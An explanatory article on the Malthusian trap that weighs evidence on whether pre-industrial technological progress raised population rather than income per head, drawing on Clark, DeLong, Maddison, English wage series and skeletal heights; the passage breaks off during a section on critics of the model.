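# Progress before the Industrial Revolution: did better technology bring more people instead of higher incomes?

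## The claim that progress before 1800 was hidden by population growth

Most economic historians hold that until about 1800 nearly everyone lived on an income not far above what keeps a family alive, and that average incomes rose little, if at all, over thousands of years. People may have made few improvements to their tools, crops and skills, or they may have kept improving them but used each gain to feed more people, so that hardly anyone ended up richer. Economists call the second mechanism the Malthusian trap, after Thomas Robert Malthus, the English clergyman who described it in 1798.

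The question came up again in 2025 as a side issue in an argument about artificial intelligence. On 4 November the computer scientist Boaz Barak published *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, an essay about whether AI will push economic growth above its long-run rate, on the blog Windows on Theory. Its epigraph is the opening of *A Brief History of Economic Time*, a 2007 *Wall Street Journal* article by the University of Rochester economist Steven Landsburg. Landsburg wrote that modern humans emerged about 100,000 years ago, and that for the next 99,800 years or so "nothing happened".

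Ben Shindel objected on X the same day. He pointed out that people in the classical Mediterranean or China could publish books, travel thousands of miles and return home, and debate philosophy. Three thousand years earlier, a city dweller on the Euphrates could write letters to family in a distant state. Three thousand years before that, the same person would probably have been a herder or farmer who knew a few hundred people, and earlier still a hunter in a band of a few dozen. Shindel thought each of these steps was greater than the Industrial Revolution. The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed, arguing that flat income reflected Malthusian population dynamics, not a lack of technological progress, and that "human capabilities grew steadily, which was reflected in population growth".

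A week later the economic historian Brad DeLong collected the exchange in *The False Calm Before Steam* and sided with Shindel and Yglesias. He had found Landsburg's line "not too smart" in 2007 and still did. He also quoted the blogger Dan Davies's rule that a writer who makes a defensible claim look like an outrageous one should not complain when readers take it as the outrageous one.

Landsburg's claim was the defensible one. After writing "nothing happened", he immediately added "Well, not quite nothing" and mentioned wars, political intrigue and the invention of agriculture. He argued that none of this did much for the quality of people's lives, since almost everyone still lived on the modern equivalent of $400 to $600 a year. When a critic attacked the article on the website Daily Speculations, Landsburg replied that he had been writing about material prosperity and that his editor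 had cut a few important exceptions. He and Yglesias more or less agree about incomes, but they disagree about what can be concluded from them.

### What the figures measure

Income per head is an economy's yearly output, in constant prices, divided by its population. Economists call the whole world's yearly output gross world product. The average does not show how income is distributed. In *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, DeLong estimates that the elite has taken about a third of the crops and a third of the crafts since 3000 BC. If the elite was small, ordinary people lived on roughly two thirds of the average.

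Neither figure measures technology. The technology level, written A, is how much a given number of people can produce from given land. A standard way to write the relation is

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is total output, Z is land and L is the number of people. The land exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly crowding lowers income: with technology fixed, 1% more people lowers income per head by about α%. Capability is a wider idea than A. It covers whatever a society knows how to do, including things that no income figure records, such as how to write a letter or keep track of the stars.

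A hypothetical valley has 1,000 people who each produce $500 worth of goods a year (the middle of Landsburg's range), and α is one half. The population then doubles while the amount of land stays the same.

| | At the start | Twice the people, same technology | Twice the people, technology up 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total output | $500,000 | $707,000 | $1,000,000 |
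| Income per head | $500 | $354 | $500 |

If technology does not change, the extra workers farm the same fields and everyone gets poorer. But if farmers have meanwhile learned to produce 41% more from a given amount of land and labour, total output doubles and income per head stays the same. A historian who had only the income figures would see $500 at both dates and might well conclude that farming had not improved.

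Similarly, Max Roser's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020), published by Our World in Data, reports that English output more than doubled in the two centuries after 1450 while population grew at the same rate, which left the average person as poor as before. Some of this population growth was recovery from the Black Death, which had cut the population from 4.8 million to 2.6 million in the three years after 1348, and such recovery doesn't require new technology. But recovery alone should have pushed incomes back down, so if they roughly held, productivity must have risen too.

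### Malthus

Malthus (1766–1834) was an Anglican curate when he wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, and later taught history and political economy at the East India Company's college. He published the book anonymously in 1798. By his own account, it grew out of a conversation with a friend about an essay by William Godwin, who, like several other writers of the day, thought society could improve more or less without limit. Malthus disagreed. He argued that population can grow faster than the food supply, so when food becomes more plentiful, population rises until food per person falls back to its earlier level. Misery and vice then keep the population from growing further. In later editions, he gave more weight to "moral restraint", chiefly late marriage, and he was still revising the book in 1826. He considered it an obvious truth that subsistence limits population, and thought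 his contribution was to investigate how the limit works.

Malthus was wrong about the future, which was the subject of his argument. Roser notes that England was already escaping the Malthusian trap when Malthus was writing. People who use his mechanism today use it to explain the past.

### The argument, premise by premise

Yglesias's reply fits in a social media post, but it packs in several claims that can fail separately. Spelled out, the argument runs:

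1. Income per head had no lasting upward trend before about 1800.
2. Population rose when income rose, and limited land then pushed income back down.
3. The improvements people made were of a kind that supports more people.
4. Technology and skill did advance, and steadily.

Premise 1 allows incomes to vary considerably. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* describes incomes that might fluctuate from year to year, or even from century to century, without trending permanently upwards. DeLong makes the same point in the title of *Yes: Pre-Modern Economies Were Meaningfully "Malthusian" (Which Does Not Mean Incomes Were Stable)*. Gregory Clark gives a much bolder version in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), that the average person of 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC.

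Angus Maddison's estimates, which many economists rely on, show income per head in western Europe more than doubling between AD 1 and 1820. Clark cites this in a draft chapter, *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, and replies that the logic of the pre-industrial economy implies living standards in 1800 no higher than those of remote ancestors. On its own, that reply would be circular, because it uses the model to establish the flat living standards that the model is supposed to explain. Premise 1 therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model.

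Premise 2 combines a claim about families with a claim about land. CORE Econ proposes that most people in poor societies wanted more children than they could afford to raise, so extra income led to larger families. DeLong's *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"* adds a motive: in a patriarchal society, reaching late middle age without a surviving son came close to social death, and about a third of people end up in that position when population barely grows. The claim about land is the one in the table's middle column. The premise needs both claims, because better technology would make people permanently richer if families did not respond to income, and population could grow without making anyone poorer if land were plentiful.

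DeLong guesses that technology before 1500 improved by something like 5% a century, and that population growth of 10% a century was enough to cancel the gain. (With α at one half, as in the valley, the two almost exactly offset.) He also estimates that a well-fed pre-industrial population grows by about 1.4% a year, which would multiply it fourfold in a century. He takes the much slower actual growth as a sign that most people were badly nourished. Epidemics and wars can hold down the numbers of well-fed people too, so slow growth alone does not prove this, but DeLong also cites skeletons, which he reads as showing about four inches of stunting.

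Premise 3 is easy to miss, and Yglesias's post doesn't discuss it. Economists distinguish subsistence goods, which help people survive and raise children, from luxuries, which people enjoy but which do not raise population. A better plough feeds more children, who in time use up the gain. Better lutes don't add to the population, so the Malthusian mechanism doesn't cancel the improvement, and a complete measure of income ought to show it.

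DeLong separates six things that people developed before 1800: technologies for manipulating nature, technologies for working together, necessities and conveniences, luxuries, culture, and technologies of domination. He considers the claim that living standards stayed near subsistence "rock solid" for the necessities and conveniences that affect survival and reproduction, but says almost nothing else is rock solid.

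Few people would dispute premise 4 in its general form. Jason Crawford, in the newsletter Roots of Progress, lists metalworking, glass blowing, the loom, the plough, watermills and windmills, ships, writing, printing and credit, all from the agricultural era, and concludes that the world of 1700 was vastly more advanced than that of 1700 BC. But the word "steadily" is doubtful, and the evidence probably supports only a long-run rise with stalls and losses. Crawford describes a pace that went from glacial to very slow, and suspects that stone-age people repeatedly invented better tools and lost them again. Europe did without the wheelbarrow for more than a thousand years. DeLong's own rough index of technology, built from income and population, hardly moves between AD 150 and 800.

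### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two different conclusions from these premises, and Yglesias drew both in one sentence.

The weak conclusion is that flat income does not show that technology stood still. It rests mainly on premise 2. If population responds to income and land is scarce, income per head stays around much the same level whether farmers slowly learn better methods or learn nothing at all, so we cannot tell from flat income which happened. This argument does not require evidence that anyone invented anything.

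The strong conclusion, that capability grew steadily, also needs premise 4, which can't be established by reasoning about births and land. The visible difference between the two worlds is their population. Where technology stands still, population should stop growing once the land is full. On DeLong's figures, world population rose from about 15 million in 3000 BC to about 500 million in AD 1500, which is hard to explain without any technological advance. This is what Yglesias meant when he said that population growth reflected growing capability.

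But population is an imperfect measure of A. Some of the increase came from farmers moving onto land that nobody had ploughed before, and whether to count that as land or technology is partly a matter of convention. Deaths from disease may have fallen for reasons unrelated to skill. People may also have come to raise families on less, in which case population would rise and income would fall without any invention. The most awkward problem for Shindel's side is that population doesn't reflect capabilities that feed nobody, and books, letters and philosophy seem to be capabilities of that kind. Inferring technology from population also assumes premise 2, so it can't separately test the whole argument. The strong conclusion needs direct evidence from the tools, crops and techniques themselves.

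### Rival readings of the flat line

The simplest explanation is that income was flat because people invented little. John Maynard Keynes took this view in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He saw no very great change in the average person's standard of life between about 2000 BC and the start of the eighteenth century, with some periods perhaps 50% better than others and at the very most 100%. He blamed a "remarkable absence of important technical improvements" and the failure of capital to accumulate. Keynes and Clark describe much the same history of living standards but explain it in incompatible ways. Landsburg's position differs from Keynes's, since his article names technological progress as the engine of prosperity and counts new methods of crop rotation among the ideas that drive it.

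Clark, Roser and Yglesias hold instead that the advance was real and that population growth absorbed it. In Clark's version, technological advances raised incomes for a while, but population growth inevitably took the gains away. Crawford agrees about this trap and recommends looking at total output, which shows the long rise. Such progress leaves a typical farmer no better off than a distant ancestor, but it produces more farmers and a larger, more powerful society.

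Shindel's examples suggest a different kind of progress, in things that income figures miss. A letter from a distant relative or a written history may have enriched someone's life without increasing the population, and it would barely affect an estimate based on grain, cloth and rent. One objection is that few people could read, and Crawford concedes that the gains at first transformed the lives of only a small elite. DeLong thinks luxuries and culture are key to the question but admits that he has no even semi-defensible way to quantify them. He combines two readings, that population growth absorbed the gains in necessities and that luxuries and culture go largely unmeasured.

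Landsburg himself gives the best argument for taking unmeasured progress seriously. Later in the same article, he writes that measured income grossly understates the improvements of the past two centuries, and guesses that Henry VIII would gladly have traded half of England for working plumbing, antibiotics for life and an Internet connection. If income figures leave out that much of the improvement since Tudor times, they may also leave out some of the improvement between ancient Sumer and Tudor England.

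## The Malthusian model: how better technology can leave income unchanged

Yglesias's argument is incomplete without a reason why population growth would cancel all of the benefit of better technology, rather than only part of it or more than all of it. Malthus gave the reason in prose, and economists now write it as a small model built on the two claims in premise 2, one about land and one about families.

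### More people on the same land

In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, Clark explains diminishing returns with a peasant who has fifty acres. Working alone, the peasant does best to let cattle or sheep fend for themselves and cull some for meat and skins. With a second worker, the farm can also keep milk cows. With more workers it can grow grain, which needs much more labour per acre but also yields more, and with still more it can become a garden, manured and hoed by hand. Output rises at every step, but each extra worker adds less than the one before. Around 1800 one acre in coastal China or Japan could feed a family, while England had nearly twenty acres for every farm worker.

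Dividing both sides of the production equation by the number of people gives income per head, y:

y = A × (Z / L)^α

Income depends on the level of technology and on land per person. For small changes, income grows at roughly μ − αn, where μ is the growth rate of technology and n is the growth rate of population.

Treating land as fixed is a simplification, since people drained swamps and cut down forests. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of English productivity from 1250 to 1870, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) count such improvements as investment and hold the land itself constant. They point out that a growing population also had to farm worse land and work each field harder, which the equation is meant to capture.

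### Fewer births or more deaths

Malthus did not think that most people in poor societies starved to death. In the 1807 edition of his *Essay*, Malthus called want of food the ultimate check on population but "never the immediate check, except in cases of actual famine". The immediate checks were the customs and diseases that scarcity produces, together with anything else that shortens life, whether or not food is short. He sorted them under two heads. The preventive check lowers births: couples who cannot afford a household marry later or never, or have fewer children once married. The positive check raises deaths, through disease, war, exhausting work and extreme poverty. ("Positive" is not a term of approval here.)

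Both checks weaken when income rises. Couples marry sooner, and fewer of their children die. The population response, γ, combines the two effects, and the model works even if only one of them operates.

Clark draws this model as two graphs, one above the other, with income per head on the horizontal axis of each. In the upper graph, the birth rate rises with income and the death rate falls. The two lines cross at one level of income, the only level at which population is stable. The lower graph has a single line that slopes downwards, because a larger population goes with a lower income. If the population starts out small, income is high and births exceed deaths. Population then grows and income falls until it reaches the level where the birth and death rates are equal. If the population starts out too large, deaths exceed births, so population shrinks and income rises to that same level.

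Technology appears only in the lower graph. A better plough shifts the line there outwards, so that more people can live at any given income. It does not move the point in the upper graph where the birth and death lines cross. Since that point determines income per person, the better plough ends up increasing the population and leaving income unchanged.

Clark argues that births and deaths stayed nearly equal because growth from about 100,000 people in 130,000 BC to 770 million in 1800 required an average of only 2.005 surviving children per woman. Women can bear twelve or more children, so something held the number of survivors down, but we can't tell from this calculation whether it was income.

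Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, reach the same result from the decisions of parents. In their model each adult divides an income between personal consumption and raising children, and always spends the same share on children. The number of surviving children is therefore that share of income divided by the cost of raising a child. Each child in the model has a single parent, so population is constant when every adult raises exactly one. That happens at an income of

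cost of raising a child ÷ share of income spent on children

If a child costs $100 and parents spend a fifth of their income on children, the equilibrium income is $500. Better technology lets parents afford more children for a time, but it doesn't change this equilibrium because it doesn't change what a child costs or the share of income parents want to spend on children.

The assumption of a constant share is convenient and surely not exact. But Ashraf and Galor note that the same predictions follow from quite different models, as long as higher living standards raise population growth and the supply of some factor, such as land, is fixed.

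### What a single improvement does

The hypothetical valley from the previous section had 1,000 people with incomes of $500 each, and α was one half. Suppose its farmers now double their technology level and then make no further improvements. Suppose also that γ is 0.1 per decade, so a doubling of income adds about 7 percentage points to the population's growth rate per decade.

| | Population | Income per head | Total output | Population growth per decade |
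|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | $500 | $500,000 | 0% |
| Just after technology doubles | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 7% |
| Later | 2,000 | $707 | $1,414,000 | 3.5% |
| Later still | 3,000 | $577 | $1,732,000 | 1.4% |
| In the end | 4,000 | $500 | $2,000,000 | 0% |

Everyone's income doubles at first. The population then grows, quickly and then more slowly, until there are four times as many people and each has $500 again. Income falls all the way back because the population keeps growing as long as income is above $500.

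The population quadruples, instead of doubling, because crowding lowers income less than proportionally. With α at one half, land per person has to fall to a quarter of its original level to halve income. In general, multiplying technology by some factor eventually multiplies population by that factor to the power 1/α.

CORE Econ gives an example on a more ordinary scale, starting with 1,500 farmers who each produce 500 kg of grain. An improvement such as the Chinese plough, which reached England in the early seventeenth century, raises output to 600 kg each. The population then grows until 2,100 farmers are again producing 500 kg each. The 20% improvement eventually supports 40% more farmers, which corresponds to an α of about 0.54. DeLong's pairing of 5% and 10% a century follows the same rule, since 1.05 squared is about 1.10.

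People who live during the adjustment are better off, and if γ is small, the adjustment may last many generations. The model therefore allows a long period of prosperity, but not a permanent gain from a single improvement.

### What continuing progress does

People did not make one improvement and then stop. When technology keeps advancing, population never quite catches up, and the equilibrium is slightly different.

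Let y₀ be the income at which population would stand still. Bouscasse and colleagues assume that population growth rises with the logarithm of income, which amounts to

n = γ × ln(y / y₀)

Income per head grows at μ − αn, so it is constant only when population grows at

n = μ / α

But population grows at that rate only if people are somewhat better off than y₀. Setting the two expressions for n equal and solving for income gives

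y = y₀ × exp(μ / (αγ))

If income is below this level, population grows too slowly to offset the gains from new technology, and income rises. If income is above it, population growth more than offsets those gains, and income falls.

Suppose technology in the valley improves by 1% every decade forever. Population then grows by 2% a decade, and income settles at $611 instead of $500. If technology improves by 2% a decade, income rises to $746 and stays there. Steady progress therefore makes people permanently richer than no progress would, but their income keeps rising only if progress keeps speeding up or something else changes, such as customs, disease or the importance of land.

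Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that, with α just under one half and γ at 0.09 per decade, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles the wage compared with no growth, and 6% a decade quadruples it. DeLong (2022), in *The Solow-Malthus Model*, derives a similar formula but calls the extra term a "nuisance" and treats it as close to one. Most of the difference comes from the growth rates they consider, since 3% a decade is about six times as fast as DeLong's 5% a century. At DeLong's rate, the values of α and γ that Bouscasse and colleagues use would put income only about 12% above the no-progress level.

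So income can stay flat even when technology improves without interruption, as Yglesias's argument requires. Steady progress keeps income somewhat higher than it would be with no progress, but nobody knows what that lower level would have been, so a historian can't tell from the level of income whether there was steady progress or none. Flat income is evidence against a large and lasting acceleration in progress, provided that birth and death patterns stayed the same.

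The model can also be used to infer technological growth from population growth. If income is in equilibrium, technology must be growing at α times the growth rate of population. Bouscasse and colleagues apply this to estimates that world population grew by 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500. With α at 0.7, the value they get from wages and population around the Black Death, this implies that technology improved by about 0.4% a decade. The calculation assumes that income per head was about the same in 1200 and 1500, which is doubtful because the period includes the Black Death. If income rose, technology grew faster than the calculation implies, and if income fell, it grew more slowly.

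### What sets the level of income

Clark calls the income at which births equal deaths the "subsistence income". The term is standard, and David Ricardo used similar reasoning in 1817 to argue that wages must always return to subsistence, a proposition that people later named the iron law of wages. It is also misleading, because it suggests that everyone in a Malthusian economy lived on the edge of starvation. By Clark's figures, an unskilled English farm labourer earned the equivalent of about nine pounds of wheat a day in 1650 and eighteen pounds in 1400. Two pounds a day would have kept the labourer alive and fit for work. (A wage also had to support a family and pay for rent and clothing, so the margin was smaller than it sounds.)

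Clark counts both dates as equilibria because population was stable at each. For 1400, this is fair only if the recurring plagues of the period count as part of its normal death rate rather than as accidents. Even so, the equilibrium was evidently not a biological constant.

DeLong describes the level at which income settles as "sociological, or socio-political, more than bio-economic". Two societies with the same land and tools can settle at different incomes if their members marry at different ages, catch different diseases or kill one another at different rates. Spending on luxuries can also raise the level.

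Marriage is the gentlest of these influences. DeLong gives the example of western Europe, where women married late, and adds that equilibrium income also rises if many women stay celibate for life. On Clark's upper graph, such customs lower the birth rate at every income, so the birth and death rate lines cross at a higher income. The population ends up smaller, and each person has more land. People also live longer, because life expectancy at birth in a population of constant size is one divided by the birth rate. A rate of 33 births a year per thousand people implies a life expectancy of about 30 years, and a rate of 20 implies 50 years.

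Disease has the same effect on income, but it works by killing people. Suppose the valley is back in its original state, with no technological progress, and a new illness kills one extra person per thousand every year, whatever their income. Deaths now exceed births at $500, so the population shrinks. The survivors have more land each, and their incomes rise. Better-fed people have more surviving children, which slows the decline and eventually stops it. With the same γ of 0.1 per decade, the valley settles at about 820 people on $553 each. The gain lasts as long as the illness does, because income has to stay higher for births to keep up with the extra deaths. A single epidemic would raise incomes only until the population recovered.

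English data provide some evidence for this. Sharp, Strulik and Weisdorf (2010), in *The Determinants of Subsistence Income in a Malthusian World*, compared death rates with the real wages of unskilled farm labourers. They found that between 1541 and 1700, a 1% higher death rate went with about 0.41% higher wages in the long run. This is notable because poverty also kills people, which alone would link higher death rates to lower wages. For 1700 to 1830 they found no clear relation, which they think fits a weakening of the Malthusian mechanism.

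Their model, which separates farming from industry, also limits the claim that better technology leaves income unchanged. Higher farm productivity still ends up increasing the population rather than income. But if industry becomes more productive, manufactured goods get cheaper relative to food, so children, who need food, become relatively expensive. Parents then buy more goods and have fewer children, and equilibrium income rises. In the data for 1541 to 1700, 1% higher industrial productivity was associated with 1.34% higher wages, though Sharp and colleagues say historical evidence on industrial productivity is hard to find, even for England.

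Voigtländer and Voth (2012) argue in *The Three Horsemen of Riches* that productivity growth explains only a small part of the rise in European incomes between 1350 and 1700, and that changes in birth and death patterns mattered far more. In their account, the plague made the survivors richer. The richer Europeans then moved into unhealthy towns and paid for more wars, both of which kept death rates high after the original shock had passed. An earlier draft of the paper said that wars contributed importantly to Europe's rise even if their short-run effects were negative.

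The simple model leaves out the damage that war does to production by burning barns, killing oxen and closing trade routes. Violence raises income per head only if it reduces the population by a larger proportion than total output. A higher income also does not necessarily mean a better life if people can expect to die younger. Clark accepts the reverse implication too, that better hygiene, public sanitation, famine relief and peace lowered material living standards before 1800.

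This, like population growth, makes it hard to infer a society's level of technology from its income. A sickly society with poor tools could have a higher income per person than a healthy one with good tools, and a country could grow richer over two centuries because its people had started to marry later.

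## How flat was income per head before 1800?

People who call pre-industrial economies stagnant may mean that income had no long-run trend, that it hardly fluctuated, or that it stayed at the minimum people need to survive. Yglesias's argument requires only that income had no long-run trend. In the Malthusian model, plagues and good harvests can push income far from its equilibrium, and that equilibrium can be well above the survival minimum. In *British Economic Growth, 1270*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) put late medieval English living standards well above "bare bones subsistence".

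Income per head didn't have to be exactly flat for population growth to absorb most of the growth in total output. If income per head had doubled between 2000 BC and AD 1700, the most that Keynes allowed for, it would have grown by about 0.02% a year, while on DeLong's figures world population grew more than thirtyfold between 3000 BC and AD 1500. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015), in *Seven centuries of European economic growth and decline*, complain that later economists turned Keynes's "no very great change" into no change at all.

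### How Maddison made his early figures

The flat line for income per head in popular charts usually comes from Angus Maddison, whose estimates go back to AD 1, or from the Maddison Project, whose researchers have updated his work since he died in 2010. Econlib, for example, cites the project's data to show a flat line from year 1 to the seventeenth century.

Maddison had almost no income data for the first millennium. He assumed that any sufficiently primitive society had an income of $400 a head in 1990 prices, and he gave nearly every country that amount or slightly more. In *A. Maddison*, a hostile review of Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy*, Clark counts 27 figures for countries and regions in AD 1000, 26 of them between $400 and $450. The early part of Maddison's line is flat because he assumed it was, so it isn't evidence for premise 1.

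The rise that follows is also partly assumed. By 1820, when better data begin, almost every society had an income well above $400, so a start at $400 guarantees growth in between. Clark points out that a floor of $700 would have produced no growth from AD 1 to 1820. Maddison also filled gaps by choosing growth rates. He gave Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland the same rate, 0.170% a year, from 1500 to 1820. He put Italian income at $1,100 in 1500, 1600 and 1700, although other historians find that real wages in northern and central Italy fell by nearly half between 1500 and 1800.

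Clark also thinks $400 is too low to believe. In 1990 it would have bought about 0.75 kg of bread a day, or 1,500 calories, with nothing left for clothes, fuel or shelter. Anthropologists who recorded what modern foragers and shifting cultivators eat found a median of 2,340 calories, much of it meat. Clark calls all of Maddison's figures before 1820 "fictions". He has an interest in rejecting them, because he believes income was flat and Maddison's estimates show it tripling in western Europe between 1000 and 1820. But his objection to the $400 floor casts as much doubt on the periods when Maddison's estimates are flat as on those when they rise.

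Newer estimates have replaced some of these numbers. According to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, all of the Maddison Project's current figures for AD 1 come from a 2009 paper by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen. They had one wheat price for Egypt between about AD 50 and 150, and three sources for the wages of unskilled workers, spread over about 250 years. From this limited evidence they estimated that the Roman Empire at its peak produced the equivalent of 680 kg of wheat per person, compared with 390 kg for subsistence. The project converts such estimates into 2011 dollars, giving $1,407 for Roman Italy and $1,116 for Egypt. The conversion assumes that the structure of prices in each country never changed, though most of what Americans bought in 2011 did not exist in Roman times.

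### Wages by the day and by the year

England has much better records. Clark collected farm labourers' day wages from 1209 onwards and compared them with prices. An unskilled day's work bought about 7 kg of bread in 1209 and about 9 kg in the 1440s. These high early wages are Clark's main evidence that income per head grew little before 1800.

Day wages alone don't show yearly income, because nobody recorded how many days most labourers worked. Historians have usually assumed 250 days a year in every century. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided the problem by collecting 6,800 payments to unskilled men on yearly contracts between 1260 and 1850. These men usually received board and lodging as well as cash. Humphries and Weisdorf valued the board and lodging at the cost of a fixed "respectability" basket, which provides one adult with 2,500 calories a day, including some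 meat and beer, plus linen, candles, fuel and rent. They then divided total earnings by the cost of the same basket.

The table gives their results for selected decades next to Clark's day wages and an index of national income per head by Broadberry and colleagues.

| Decade | Yearly contracts (baskets a year) | Day wages × 250 days (baskets a year) | National income per head (1700 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
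| 1300s | 1.23 | 1.48 | 48 |
| 1440s | 1.78 | 3.87 | 68 |
| 1590s | 1.34 | 2.08 | 62 |
| 1690s | 1.93 | 1.86 | 100 |
| 1790s | 2.52 | 2.24 | 131 |

Between the 1440s and the 1790s, day wages fell by 42% and yearly earnings rose by 42%. Both can be true if people began working many more days a year. On these figures, a day labourer needed about 115 days to match a yearly contract in the 1440s and about 280 in the 1790s. English families would then have become richer mainly because men gave up leisure, and a day's work would have bought no more than before. Premise 1 is about income per head, which still rose.

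Humphries and Weisdorf estimate days worked indirectly, by dividing one wage series by the other, so an error in either would look like a change in working time. Clark says there is minimal direct evidence for such an "Industrious Revolution". Humphries and Weisdorf point to scattered records that fit their estimate, including a medieval working year of 165 days, one of 330 days during the Industrial Revolution, and accounts from 1361–62 in which 21 weeks of work earned a full year's pay.

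Humphries and Weisdorf's method also smooths out the ups and downs in real earnings. Around 1300, board and lodging made up about four fifths of a man's earnings. Because they use the same basket of goods to value board and lodging and to adjust for prices, that part of the series can't change. The board workers actually received probably got worse in hard times. When Humphries and Weisdorf let its quality vary with cash pay, the bad periods became worse and the recoveries stronger, but the rise after 1600 remained. They also checked their values against cases where employers paid for a worker's board in cash or grain, and found fairly good agreement except in the mid-sixteenth century.

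Even so, an unskilled man was poor throughout. Until about 1700, his yearly earnings could buy at most two baskets, enough for himself and a wife.

### National income

Wages leave out rents and profits. In *The Malthus delusion*, a review of *A Farewell to Alms*, Persson (2008) argues that wages are a poor guide to income per head because they move whenever the division of income between workers and landowners changes. After the Black Death, for example, labourers could bargain for a larger share.

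Historians of Britain and Holland estimate income by adding up the output of each part of the economy, using sources such as manorial accounts, probate inventories, tithe files and customs records. *English Economic Growth*, by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, finds that English income per head grew by 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700, enough to more than double it. Most of the growth came in two bursts, one around the Black Death and the other in the second half of the seventeenth century. Income per head hardly rose in the two and a half centuries between them.

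Population fell during the first burst and stagnated during the second. Fouquet and Broadberry conclude that Britain had growth in both population and income per head only after 1700. These bursts fit the Malthusian model only if income fell back as population recovered, other things being equal. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, report that income did fall back in Italy, while Britain and the Netherlands stayed richer.

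Estimates of income per head show no trend between 1300 and 1800 in Italy or Spain, nor do the newer series for France, Sweden, Poland, Portugal and Germany. In the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, income per head jumped in the mid-seventeenth century, when the wars between the Ming and Qing dynasties killed a large part of the population. It kept up with the leading parts of Europe until about 1700, then began a long decline as population grew faster than the cultivated area.

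Some of these series are less reliable than others. For Italy and Spain, researchers estimate farm output indirectly, from population, wages and food prices, and assume that the rest of the economy grew roughly in line with the towns. An Italian series made this way therefore isn't independent evidence for trends inferred from wages or town sizes.

Premise 1 therefore holds for most of the places with data but fails in north-western Europe, most clearly in England. By the figures in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, England's population grew by half, from 5.8 million around 1300 to 8.7 million around 1800. National income per head rose about 2.7-fold over the same period, so most of the growth in output went into higher incomes rather than a larger population. Some historians put the population of 1300 a million lower, which changes the split but not the conclusion. Even Clark's day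 wages rose by half between the 1300s and the 1790s, about as much as population. They look flat or falling only if the comparison starts after the Black Death.

### Skeletons and the move to farming

Before there were written accounts, the best evidence on living standards is body height, because badly fed or sickly children grow into shorter adults. Clark relies on it for his claim that people lived no better in 1800 than in 100,000 BC. He gives these figures for men:

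| Group | Height |
|---|---|
| Mesolithic and Neolithic Europeans, from skeletons | 169 cm |
| Various societies before about AD 1000 | 166 cm |
| Modern foragers and shifting cultivators | 165 cm |
| England, about 1820 | 168 cm |
| India, about 1820 | 162 cm |
| Richest modern societies | 178 cm |

An Englishman of 1820 had iron tools, cotton shirts and newspapers but was no taller than a European of the Stone Age. Height is a good measure of whether children had the basics that subsistence goods provide, enough food and protection from disease. It reflects total income poorly, because a labourer in a crowded, unhealthy town could own far more than a forager and still be shorter.

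DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, a page for a graduate course, writes that people got "shorter, sicker, and more unequal" when they gave up foraging for wheat, rice and maize. Clark's height figure of 169 cm can't be used to check this, because it pools Mesolithic foragers with Neolithic farmers. If DeLong is right, farming, the most important invention before the Industrial Revolution, left the typical person worse off. That would strongly support the weak conclusion that living standards are no guide to technology. But in the simple model, if only technology improves, income should return to its old level, not settle below it. For income to stay lower, birth or death rates must also have changed, as they would have if settled women had children more often.

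Historians dispute the evidence on height. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a post by an ancient historian on the blog Book and Sword, rejects the idea that people in the past were all very short and cites J. Geoffrey Kron's work on skeletons. The archaeologist Ian Morris judged that there were too few skeletons from ancient Greece to support a strong conclusion.

Clark's claim is plausible for the world as a whole, because most people in 1800 lived in Asia, where Indian men were short and Chinese incomes had been falling. It is much harder to defend for England or Holland. The claim also covers times far earlier than its evidence, which comes from modern foragers and skeletons from roughly the last ten thousand years. Persson adds that Clark shifts between average income and the median person's income, and concedes that inequality could raise the average.

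### Efflorescences

An efflorescence is a period of higher prosperity that eventually ends, often after centuries. Pseudoerasmus (2015), in *Economic Growth in Ancient Greece*, reports Morris's estimate that Greek living standards rose by 50 to 100% between 800 and 300 BC. Morris relied mainly on evidence that houses became larger and people died at older ages.

Rome was probably richer than most later societies, but nobody knows by how much. Scheidel and Friesen's estimate of income per head for the empire as a whole, 680 kg of wheat, is about 1.7 times subsistence. A year earlier, Persson cited estimates ranging from just over twice subsistence to four or five times. He thought Europe did not get back to Roman levels until the end of the Middle Ages.

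Broadberry, Guan and Li find in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* that China had the highest living standards in the world under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) but had fallen behind Italy by 1300. Broadberry and Zhai put income per head in the region around the Song capital, Kaifeng, at more than twice the British level, though comparing a capital region with a whole country favours China. The economic historian Peter Solar criticised how the Chinese series handled government spending. Broadberry, Guan and Li corrected this in a restatement of the paper and kept their main findings.

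Holland has the best data. Fouquet and Broadberry report that income per head there rose by 70% between 1505 and 1595, as trade expanded and workers moved out of farming. Income per head then stopped rising for almost two centuries.

Other gains disappeared altogether. Italian income rose by 40% between 1350 and 1420, collapsed in the middle of the fifteenth century, and took more than 400 years to recover. Income fell by about 40% in Portugal in the first half of the sixteenth century, and by almost 30% in Sweden in three decades of the early eighteenth. Fouquet and Broadberry also counted how often their six European economies grew by at least 1.5% a year for four years running. Before 1800 such runs covered 1 to 2% of all years, compared with 40% in the twentieth century. Incomes before 1800 clearly fluctuated, but in most places growth did not last.

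### Did the Malthusian trap exist?

The blogger Rafael Guthmann thinks that swings of this size refute the Malthusian model. In *The Malthusian Trap Never Existed*, he estimates income from the share of Europeans living in towns of more than 5,000 people, because he doubts that Clark's wages are representative. Richer people spend a smaller part of their income on food, so more of them can work away from the land.

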